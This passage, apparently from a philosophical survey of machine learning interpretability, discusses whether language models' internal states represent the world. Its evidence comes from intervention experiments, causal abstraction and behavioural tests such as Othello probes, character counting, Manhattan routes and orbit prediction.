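Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even complete agreement wouldn't show what the models represent. Engineers use "representation" for any internal encoding that helps a network perform its task, and in that sense models plainly have similar representations. But saying that models represent reality means that their states have content, and so can be right or wrong about something.

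Fodor's disjunction problem shows why agreement between systems doesn't establish what their internal states represent. If a horse in bad light produces the same internal state as a dog, the state might represent dogs, or it might represent anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. A second system that responds the same way would agree with the first on every picture, but their agreement is consistent with both interpretations. Adding a hundred more such systems would make it less likely that the pattern was an accident of one system's training, but it wouldn't show which interpretation is correct.

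The disjunction problem arises even when the match between two models is real and exact. Landau and Keren think the findings of Gröger and colleagues make it a practical problem, because many of the apparent similarities between large models were due to chance. But the correction for chance bears on whether two models match at all, which is a separate question.

Agreement can still be evidence about content, given a theory of what content depends on. If content depends on the right kind of causal connection, it matters whether the structure comes from the world or only from how people describe it, and comparing text with photographs can help to tell which. Landau and Keren favour theories on which content depends on function, including functions a system acquires through learning. On such theories, researchers have to find out which parts of a model read a given state, what those parts do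 with it, and how that contributes to the model's successes and failures.

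## Experiments that change the internal structure

Researchers change a model's activation vectors while it is running to test whether the vectors' arrangement affects what the model writes. Probes and comparisons between models can't show this because they only read the vectors.

### How an intervention tests use

Suppose a model's vectors for the days of the week lie on a circle, and the model answers "Wednesday" when asked which day comes two days after Monday. To test whether the model uses the circle, a researcher first runs it normally and records its vector for "Monday" at some layer. She then runs the same question again, moves that vector to Friday's place on the circle, changes nothing else, and lets the later layers finish the calculation. If those layers read the day from the vector's position on the circle, the model should answer "Sunday". Engels and colleagues did experiments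 of this kind on Mistral and Llama, and found that moving the point around the circle shifted the models' answers.

Almost any large change to a vector will make a model's answers worse, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. The prediction has to be specific. Getting the predicted answer, "Sunday", is much stronger evidence, because a random change would rarely produce it. Researchers can also make a random change of the same size and check that it has less effect.

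A failed intervention can also mislead, because the model may hold the same information in another layer or in the vector for a later word, and changing one copy leaves the others in place.

### Board games, capitals and coordinates

The experiment that made this approach well known used the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activation vectors, then adjusted the vectors until the probes classified a particular disc as the other colour. The model's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't just have been recalling sequences from its training data. Li's team needed nonlinear probes, but Neel Nanda and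 colleagues found that linear probes are enough if they label discs "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Shifting the activation vectors along the direction that separates the two labels also changes the model's moves.

In work on capitals from the same period, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick added a vector that had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams reports that in other cases it often moved the right capital up the model's ranking of possible next tokens without changing the answer. It failed less often on other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. The models seem to use a "capital of" step, but it is probably not their only way of finding a capital.

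Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried the same thing with geographic location. They trained a probe to read latitude and longitude from the vectors that GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, produces for city names. They then took the vector at the end of a city's name, halfway through the model, and adjusted it 80 times to move the probe's reading closer to the city's true position. The model's accuracy at naming the city's country rose by about 0.2 percentage points. When they adjusted the vectors to move the reading away from the true position, accuracy fell almost to zero.

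Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already doing about as well as it could. The right country's score fell by 9.25 on average, which divides its odds by about 10,000 if the other scores stay the same. This fall is less impressive than it looks, because a vector can move away from the right answer indefinitely. The 80 steps may have taken it far outside the range that the later layers normally receive, so the large fall might come from damage to the vector.

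They also ran a more specific test, though on a separate classifier they had trained to name countries from the model's final layer. They pushed Tokyo's vector towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil went up and those for Japan, China and South Korea went down, as one would expect if the coordinates matter, but the classifier's answer stayed the same. The coordinates seem to have some influence on the choice of country, but most of the information about the country must come from elsewhere, perhaps from a direct link between the city's name and the country's name.

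### Counting characters along a curve

Anthropic researchers have found a much clearer case of a model using geometry. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it can't see when a line is nearly full, as a person can. It has to count the characters so far, infer the limit from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In one example from the paper, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings the line to 46 characters, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" brings it to 51, which doesn't.

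When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe could read the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the counts don't lie along a straight line. The researchers think the curve is a compromise, because neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart on a straight line, while giving each count its own dimension would use up too many dimensions.

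They tested the curve in two ways. Deleting the part of the vector that lies in these few dimensions did a lot of harm to predictions of line breaks and little to other predictions. They also replaced one count with another,

new vector = old vector − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ₄₂ is the average vector for a count of 42 and μ_c is the average for some other count c. They made this change at the last two tokens in three early layers, and the model changed its decision about the line break. Changing only the six dimensions was enough.

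To work out how much room is left, the model compares the curve for the current count with a similar curve for the line's width. A simplified version with circles shows how this works. Put the count n at an angle of 6n° and the width w at 6w°. One attention head rotates the count by a fixed offset of d characters and takes the dot product, which gives

score = cos 6(w − n − d)°.

With w = 50 and d = 8, the score is 1 when the line has 42 characters and about 0.31 when it has 30, so this head responds most strongly when eight characters remain. Other heads use other offsets, and together the heads give a precise estimate of the number of characters remaining. Later layers represent this estimate and the next word's length along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

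This is the kind of evidence that Williams's condition of causal sensitivity requires. The model responds to how two vectors are placed relative to each other, so the position of either one alone doesn't determine its response. The match between the model's counts and the real ones also explains its success, since a model with the wrong count breaks lines in the wrong places. But the model is counting characters in its own input, so the experiment avoids the dispute over whether models represent cities or only text about cities, and can't settle it.

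### Replacing a model's states with a formula

A position on a curve can represent a count, but a sentence also has a structure. If a model added up its vectors for the words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed that a network could avoid this by tying each word, which he called a filler, to a role such as subject or object. Smolensky and others have now tested whether trained networks do something similar. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reproduce the networks' activation vectors with the formula

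v = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is the vector for a filler, each r is the vector for its role, and W and b stretch, turn and shift the result. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. For example, let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1), while "dogs chase cats" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). Without the roles, both would be (1, 1).

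McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to a network's vectors, then replaced those vectors with the formula's. If the rest of the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured what the rest of the network needs to produce them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports the same kind of substitution in small recurrent networks, with separate scores for how closely the vectors match and how often the output is still right.

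The largest test used GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose parameters are public. The model had to do arithmetic, solve syllogisms, work out what short programs return, and rewrite sentences in three ways, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. McCoy and colleagues replaced its vectors for the input at every layer, except those for wording that all the examples shared. On every task, average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

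They also edited single parts of a structure. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model normally answers −14. They subtracted the formula's vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", and the answer changed to −34. Edits of this type worked about 98% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists, and the model continued as though its input had been the altered sentence. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

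Editing a word's own vectors was usually enough to swap it for another word. Moving a word to a new role worked much less well without also editing the vectors of other words. So an experimenter who edited only the word's own vectors could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the structure.

This is strong evidence that the model uses grammatical and logical structure, at least on tasks like these. But the researchers wrote the examples from templates and chose the roles, some as specific as the second letter in the list named x in a program. A successful substitution also doesn't show that the network makes every distinction the formula does. And the tasks don't require knowing what the words stand for. A system could put "The spy helped the poet" into the passive without having any state that is about spies.

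### Whether structure has to be guaranteed

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain a basic feature of human thought, which they called systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". A system that builds sentences from symbols has this ability automatically, because it builds both sentences from the same parts and the same relation. A neural network could in principle represent one sentence and not the other.

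In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue that the challenge was always about more than behaviour, so answers like the one McCoy and colleagues' results suggest miss the point. They imagine creatures whose language has exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would be enough to produce all the right behaviour, but if every creature had all four sentences, the list wouldn't explain why none had only three.

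Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a well-known attempt to meet the challenge. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a small network on many invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating a disc three times. They reported that it could apply an operation to a disc it had only seen alone. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the same grammar and tried 100 random test strings, each with every assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 of them right and always got 25 wrong. On one string, its accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, although the choice of colour should make no difference. It had trained on operations whose outputs were two to eight discs long, and it couldn't learn to repeat a disc once or nine times.

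These failures are serious, but they come from one small network trained on one family of languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks with generic architectures don't behave systematically, which goes well beyond what they tested. Their point about explanation doesn't depend on the experiments, and McCoy and colleagues' findings don't refute it. GPT-OSS developed its role-and-filler structure through training, and its architecture didn't guarantee that it would. McCoy and colleagues also describe the structure as approximate and suggest that a network might develop it only for combinations it has encountered. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object.

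The two papers are therefore compatible, since one describes what a trained network contains and the other is about why a mind would have to contain it. Only the first issue matters for whether a particular model uses a structure, because a model can learn to use one even if nothing guaranteed that it would.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interventions are most informative when they test a complete hypothesis about how a network reaches its answers. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. For example, a pair of matching shapes and a pair of matching faces count as alike.

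A small circuit can solve this. It has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each either 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

To find out whether a neural network solves the puzzle in this way, researchers can use an interchange intervention. They run the system on one input, but give some internal part the value it would have had on another input. In the circuit, it works like this:

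| Run | A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other input | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original input, with B₂ from the other | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both normal runs give 0, but the mixed run gives 1. If some part of a network plays the role of B₂, then copying that part's state from one run to the other should change the network's answer from 0 to 1. If the copied state carried only the other run's answer, the network would still give 0. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that are correct.

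The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if predictions like this hold for every relevant intervention. Geiger and colleagues write the requirement as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the circuit, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the circuit, and τ translates the network's states into the circuit's. In other words, one gets the same result by intervening on the network and then translating as by translating first and then intervening on the circuit.

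They give a hand-built network in which this is easy to see. Its first two internal units compute A₁ − A₂ and A₂ − A₁, with any negative result replaced by 0. Both units are 0 when A₁ and A₂ are equal, and one unit is 1 when they differ, so the pair does the job of B₁. The units of trained networks rarely match a circuit this neatly. In an earlier experiment with a network that had learned this puzzle, Geiger and other colleagues couldn't match B₁ and B₂ to any sets of units. They found the circuit only after rotating the space of activation vectors, which mixes the units together.

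Jacqueline Harding gives three criteria for when an internal state R represents a property P. R must carry information about P, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for R to misrepresent P. Suppose A₃ and A₄ stand for the expressions on two faces. B₂ carries information about whether the expressions match, and the circuit uses that information. If both faces are smiling and someone sets B₂ to 0, B₂ misrepresents them and the circuit gives the wrong answer. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to meet all three criteria. Gurnee and colleagues even found character sequences that act like visual illusions by interfering with the attention heads used to estimate position.

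*Use and usability* (2026) suggests another way error could arise. If a system can use only information in a certain format, such as information a linear reader can extract, even the best such reader's mistakes may count as misrepresentations.

Geiger and colleagues say they take the content of the inputs and outputs for granted. B₂ is about faces only because A₃ and A₄ already are. This leaves the hardest question open for a text-only model, whose inputs and outputs are tokens. Tracing a state's role between those tokens doesn't establish that the tokens are about anything beyond text.

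### Any network, any algorithm

The rotation in Geiger's experiment gave the researchers only a little freedom in choosing the mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the mapping, and under fairly weak conditions, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. The network must be large enough and give the same outputs as the algorithm, different inputs must produce different activation vectors at each layer, and every output must be reachable from each layer.

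The picture puzzle shows why most clearly. If different inputs always produce different activation vectors, then each vector works as a label for its input. A flexible enough mapping can identify the input from its label, calculate B₁ and B₂ itself, and output them as if they had been read from the network. In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes B₂ in the mapped version and translates the result back into an activation vector. The mapping can be constructed so that this vector makes the later layers give the right answer. The intervention then succeeds even if the network itself never calculates B₁ or B₂. Newman's objection relied on a similar freedom to invent a relation that makes any two collections match.

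Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used a task in which a model has to continue a sentence like "Anna and Piotr went to the market, and Piotr handed a bag to" with the name that appears only once. Language models with random parameters can't do this, and neither can the smallest trained Pythia models. Yet with a flexible mapping, Sutter and colleagues matched both kinds of model to an algorithm for the task with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy.

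A perfect score from an intervention doesn't by itself show that a network uses an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss structure that networks store in other ways, but if they allow any mapping, they will find whatever they look for. The first risk is real, because the counts in the character-counting study lie on a curve, although the researchers could still work within a six-dimensional linear subspace.

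### Asking a mapping to predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even grant that, in a minimal sense, the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that this always explains anything. A good mapping has to predict behaviour on inputs that were not used to construct it. For example, if a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, the hypothesis that she compares each pair and then compares the results should also predict what she will do with arrows pointing up and down.

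They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which mappings passed a test like this. A model had to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and in variants of the task the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The researchers had used linear mappings to locate variables inside the model, and these variables helped predict which variants it would get right.

McCoy and colleagues also fitted their formula without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. A formula that had only memorised pairs could identify the leftover letters but would have to guess their positions. With three unfamiliar pairs, it would be right one time in six, because three letters can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The fitted formulas usually did much better than this, including on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks (the exception was arithmetic).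 As expected, the method failed on new pairs when McCoy and colleagues tried it on networks they had deliberately built without a systematic way of combining roles and fillers.

Prediction is a good requirement, but a powerful mapping might meet it by doing the computation itself. A mapping that is a large network and has learned to compare pictures might handle arrows correctly because it has learned the puzzle's rule, while the network under study only passes on which pictures were present. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the mapping simple and trying the same kind of mapping on an untrained network, as they do with probes. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that this comparison can be informative, because the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as training went on.

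A mapping is also more credible if it correctly predicts the network's mistakes. Suppose a network wrongly treats two different arrows as the same. If the proposed circuit is right, the network should fail on exactly those puzzles where that error changes the answer. Researchers can check this without altering the network, so the test doesn't depend on a translated vector chosen using the mapping.

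With these precautions, the theorem doesn't undermine the best evidence of use. A researcher decides which algorithm to test, but not whether it will predict what the network does next. This also partly answers the worry that the researcher's interests determine which relation counts.

### Facts against word statistics

A simple mapping that predicts well may still fit two structures equally well. Williams proposes an experiment that would separate the facts from the word statistics in cases such as Australia's, where he expects them to differ.

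In separate tests, the experimenter would adjust the vectors at one layer to more closely match either the facts, which favour Canberra, or the word counts, which favour Sydney. If the model relies on a match with the facts, the first change should help more than the second at some layer. Weakening the match with the facts should also do more harm than weakening the match with the word counts.

The task a model was trained on again determines what counts as helping. Williams would check whether a text predictor's outputs become more probable across a range of contexts, and whether a model trained on human ratings gives more accurate answers.

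In June 2025, Williams treated this comparison as work still to be done. The closest experiment he discusses is by Chen and colleagues. He objects that they scored their models against the true countries, even though the models had been trained only to predict text. His other objection is that they changed only the match with the map, so they couldn't tell whether a match with word statistics would have mattered more. The later studies by Gurnee and colleagues and by McCoy and colleagues don't make the comparison either, because neither concerns facts outside the text.

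Even if the match with Canberra clearly helped more, a sceptic could still say that the model tracks a more specific pattern of words. "Australia" may appear more with "Sydney" overall, but people who write "the capital of Australia is" presumably go on to write "Canberra" most of the time. This reply would fail only where most writers get the answer wrong. Williams's imagined case, in which Poland quietly moves its capital to Kraków, is too extreme to be a useful test, because a text-only model would have almost no way to learn the truth.

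A better test would use mistakes that are common in casual writing but corrected in careful sources. A model could learn the right answer from the careful minority and still have to predict the mistake when it continues a careless writer's text. If an experimenter found an internal step that held the right answer in both careful and careless text, and changing it altered the prediction in both, the step would be hard to explain as a summary of what people usually write.

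## Tests of behaviour against internal structure

Most people judge whether a language model understands something by asking it questions, without looking at its activation vectors. We judge each other the same way, so it isn't obvious what looking inside could add if the answers are good enough. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known reason for looking inside.

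### A machine that looks up its answers

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so Block considered a definition that doesn't depend on a judge. By this definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

Block then described a machine that meets the definition. People could type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A vast team of programmers lists all those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block says this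 machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it prints. He compares it to a man who looks like a chess genius because he plays two grandmasters at once and secretly copies each one's moves against the other.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. His argument rules out only some ways of producing answers, so a machine wouldn't have to work like a human brain to be intelligent, and neither would Martians who processed information quite differently from us. He admitted that he couldn't say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks. He therefore gave a reason to look inside a system, but not to look for geometry in particular.

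The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) replies that no memorising machine could pass the Turing Test. If the judge can choose from 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the machine needs 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ stored conversations, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block's machine is still a counterexample to the definition, because it only has to be possible in principle. But the reply matters when we use behaviour as evidence about real systems, because it shows that a real program that talks sensibly for an hour isn't a lookup table.

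A more realistic worry is that a model relies on many shortcuts, each of which works for some inputs. To tell shortcuts from more general structure, researchers need tasks on which the two would produce different answers.

### Rotated and scrambled worlds

Suppose you are lost in a forest and a companion points out north. You can then work out south, east and west. If your companion points east by mistake, you will take west to be south. Your answer is wrong, but it shows that you know how the directions relate to each other.

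Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, built an experiment on this idea. They wrote small grids of zeros containing a single 1, and labelled each grid with the direction of the 1 from the centre. They prompted a model with labelled grids for some directions, such as north, east and northeast, then asked it to label grids for others, such as south and west. They also made rotated and scrambled versions of the task. In the rotated version, they turned all the labels by the same angle. After a quarter turn clockwise, for example, a 1 at the right-hand edge is "north" and one at the left-hand edge is "south". In the scrambled version, they assigned the labels at random. They did the same with 367 colour names and the numerical codes computers use for colours.

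The table gives results for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on directions and colours missing from the examples.

| First answer correct | Ordinary | Rotated | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Guessing among the eight directions would give 13%. GPT-2 models, which have at most 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than that on directions.

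Comparing the ordinary and rotated versions helps show whether GPT-3 relied on memorised pairs. The web contains many lists of colours with their codes, so a model could do well on the ordinary version from memory, but memorised pairs would be useless after a rotation. GPT-3's scores barely changed, which is good evidence that it relied on relations between the words. The low scores on the scrambled version are less informative, because nothing in the examples determines where the missing labels belong, so any learner would do badly.

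GPT-3 was still wrong most of the time. The direction task may also need little structure, since a model that has learned from text that "north" and "south" are opposites already has much of what the task requires. Colours are a harder test, and GPT-3's mistakes on them were often close, such as "wine" for dark red. The results show that a model can carry a pattern of relations over to a new case. But because Patel and Pavlick didn't examine any activation vectors, they don't show that the geometry of the model's vectors makes this possible.

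### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a known structure, the street map of Manhattan. They trained networks from scratch on routes through its 4,580 intersections. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", and the network had to predict the next turn. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks.

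The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible. A linear probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection from the activation vectors more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues doubt that legal moves prove much. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

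Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network allows the same continuations after any two partial routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The network trained on random walks passed this compression test in half the cases, and the one trained on shortest routes in only a tenth. They also reconstructed the map implied by the routes each network produced. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, they got a much better map, so occasional random errors couldn't explain the result.

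A further test forced the networks to take detours. With no detours, the shortest-route network produced a valid route 99% of the time. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced this to 69%, and replacing half reduced it to zero. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced.

They found a similar pattern in large language models. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 passed the compression test only 21% of the time.

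### A good map and a lost driver

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activation vectors of the random-walk network and found an almost complete map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the vectors at least 90% of the time. The vectors also encoded most of the streets connecting the intersections.

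To check whether the network uses this map, they moved the taxi inside the network. They picked two intersections, X and T, that were each one turn from the destination but needed different turns to reach it. When the ride arrived at X, they changed the activation vector h to

h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X,

where u_T and u_X are the directions in activation space that stand for the two intersections. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would be right at T. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8% of trials when they used random intersections.

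They trace the illegal turns to the network losing track of the current intersection. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, so their directions overlap. The signal for the current intersection gets weak when a ride is already long and the destination is still far away. This almost never happens in training but is much more common in Vafa and colleagues' tests. Another intersection's signal can then be stronger, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal there. These mistakes follow a pattern, so a comparison with random errors couldn't have detected them.

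The compression test has a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and found that the network had located both routes in every pair at the correct intersection, but 94 pairs failed the test. The failures arose later, during long and unusual continuations.

Adding the correct position signal after every move raised the share of routes with only legal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with deliberately unhelpful detours from 63% to 72%. Errors in tracking position therefore explain some of the network's failures, but perhaps not all of them.

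The reply also doesn't extend to the network trained on shortest routes.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced at random | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced at random | 0% | 97% |
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 99.6% |

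Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about the shortest-route network and too pessimistic about the other network. Checking only whether the networks made legal turns could not have revealed the difference between the two.

In the network's map, intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, even if they are far apart in the city, and closeness has a weaker effect. This limits the damage when the network confuses two intersections, because a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other. Beckmann and colleagues could still read latitude and longitude almost perfectly from the vectors (R² = 0.988), but they note that they haven't shown that the network uses this layout. They have evidence that it uses the taxi's current intersection and the direction of the destination, but not that it uses distances on the map.

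Other researchers have changed what the networks are trained to predict. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores for shortest routes when a network predicts several turns at once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), the network also learns to predict its own next activation vector. Beckmann and colleagues found that this raised the share of streets a probe could recover from 82% to 95% in networks of the same size, but the networks' success with detours hardly changed.

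### Orbits and the law of gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law that explains them. They trained it on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions on new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

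They then gave the network a small amount of further training on a new task, such as predicting the force on a planet, and examined how it generalised. They call this an inductive bias probe, but unlike a linear probe it never reads activation vectors. The idea is that a network that had already learned Newton's mechanics should pick up the right rule from a few examples. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

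m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when they applied it to a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and positions.

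They also tested three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 points in time and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The models weren't told that these numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. All three models can recite Newton's law, so stating a law is evidently different from recognising where it applies.

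Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the set-up for the orbit network's failure. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens with random starting vectors, so the network had to learn which positions are next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise in training, and varied how many past positions a network could use.

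When a network was given 100 past positions, linear probes could recover the shape of the ellipse from its activation vectors almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The networks given 100 positions had learned something like Kepler's solution, and those given two had learned something like Newton's. Kepler's solution gave more accurate long-range predictions.

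It isn't surprising that the force appears when a network can use only two positions. For short time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration is the only part that the network can't get by simple addition and subtraction. Liu and colleagues' restriction almost dictates the solution. They also relied on probes and didn't intervene, so they haven't shown that either kind of network uses what the probes found. Their experiment does show, however, that the original network's failure isn't a general limit on this type of network. It also shows why "the model has no world model" can be a misleading verdict. A network may have learned a real structure in the data that differs from the one the researchers were looking for.

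### Two networks that draw the same skull

Block's machine is imaginary, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two real networks that behave alike and work very differently. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point draws a picture. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from small random variations. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary training to make a second network draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

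Because the inputs are points in a picture, Kumar and colleagues could also show each internal unit's output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units handle features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the internal pictures are a patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder network can make the skull open its mouth wider or wink, while similar changes to the trained network only smear the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled, because the network computes the same regularity several times and mixes it with others.

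Kumar and colleagues checked whether the second network's features were in fact orderly but stored in mixtures of units, and still found disorder. Their result clearly shows that the same outputs can come from very different structures, but it is weaker evidence about which structure to expect in a language model. A network that has to reproduce one picture is trained on every point it will ever have to colour, so treating the two halves separately doesn't make its output worse. A language model constantly gets new inputs, on which a patchwork of separate solutions is more likely to fail. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls instead of one might have produced a more unified network.

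Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They take this to show that it used different procedures for the two sums. It might instead have used one procedure that the animal words disrupted, much as the taxi network used one good map but sometimes lost track of its position. GPT-4 gets the animal sum right, but they acknowledge that this could be either because it has a single method for addition or because its separate procedures cover more cases.

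### From small networks to models that prove theorems

The taxi, orbit and skull networks are tiny compared with the leading models of late 2026, and each learned from one narrow kind of data. They still show that we can't infer an orderly internal structure from accurate output, or the lack of one from strange errors. Making a model larger doesn't make either inference valid.

We can't tell from the small networks how often large models have the structure in question. The taxi results depended heavily on whether the routes were efficient or random, and a large model's training data resembles neither. Varied data helped the taxi network, which is some reason to expect more structure in models trained on far more varied text, but this is only an analogy. Scale and specialisation haven't removed the problem everywhere. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that leading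 systems built to simulate environments still fail to learn faithful dynamics, though these aren't language models. The failures of GPT-3, GPT-4 and the 2025 models are also poor evidence about their successors.

Those successors have proved major mathematical conjectures that were open when most of these studies began. Some of the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

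An open conjecture has no known proof or disproof, so a lookup table of existing answers couldn't have supplied one. Mathematicians guided some of the work, but a model's contribution to a new proof can't echo its programmers the way Aunt Bertha's replies do. Loose associations between words are also very unlikely to produce a long argument in which each step depends on earlier ones. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that the models contain structure they can reuse in new situations.

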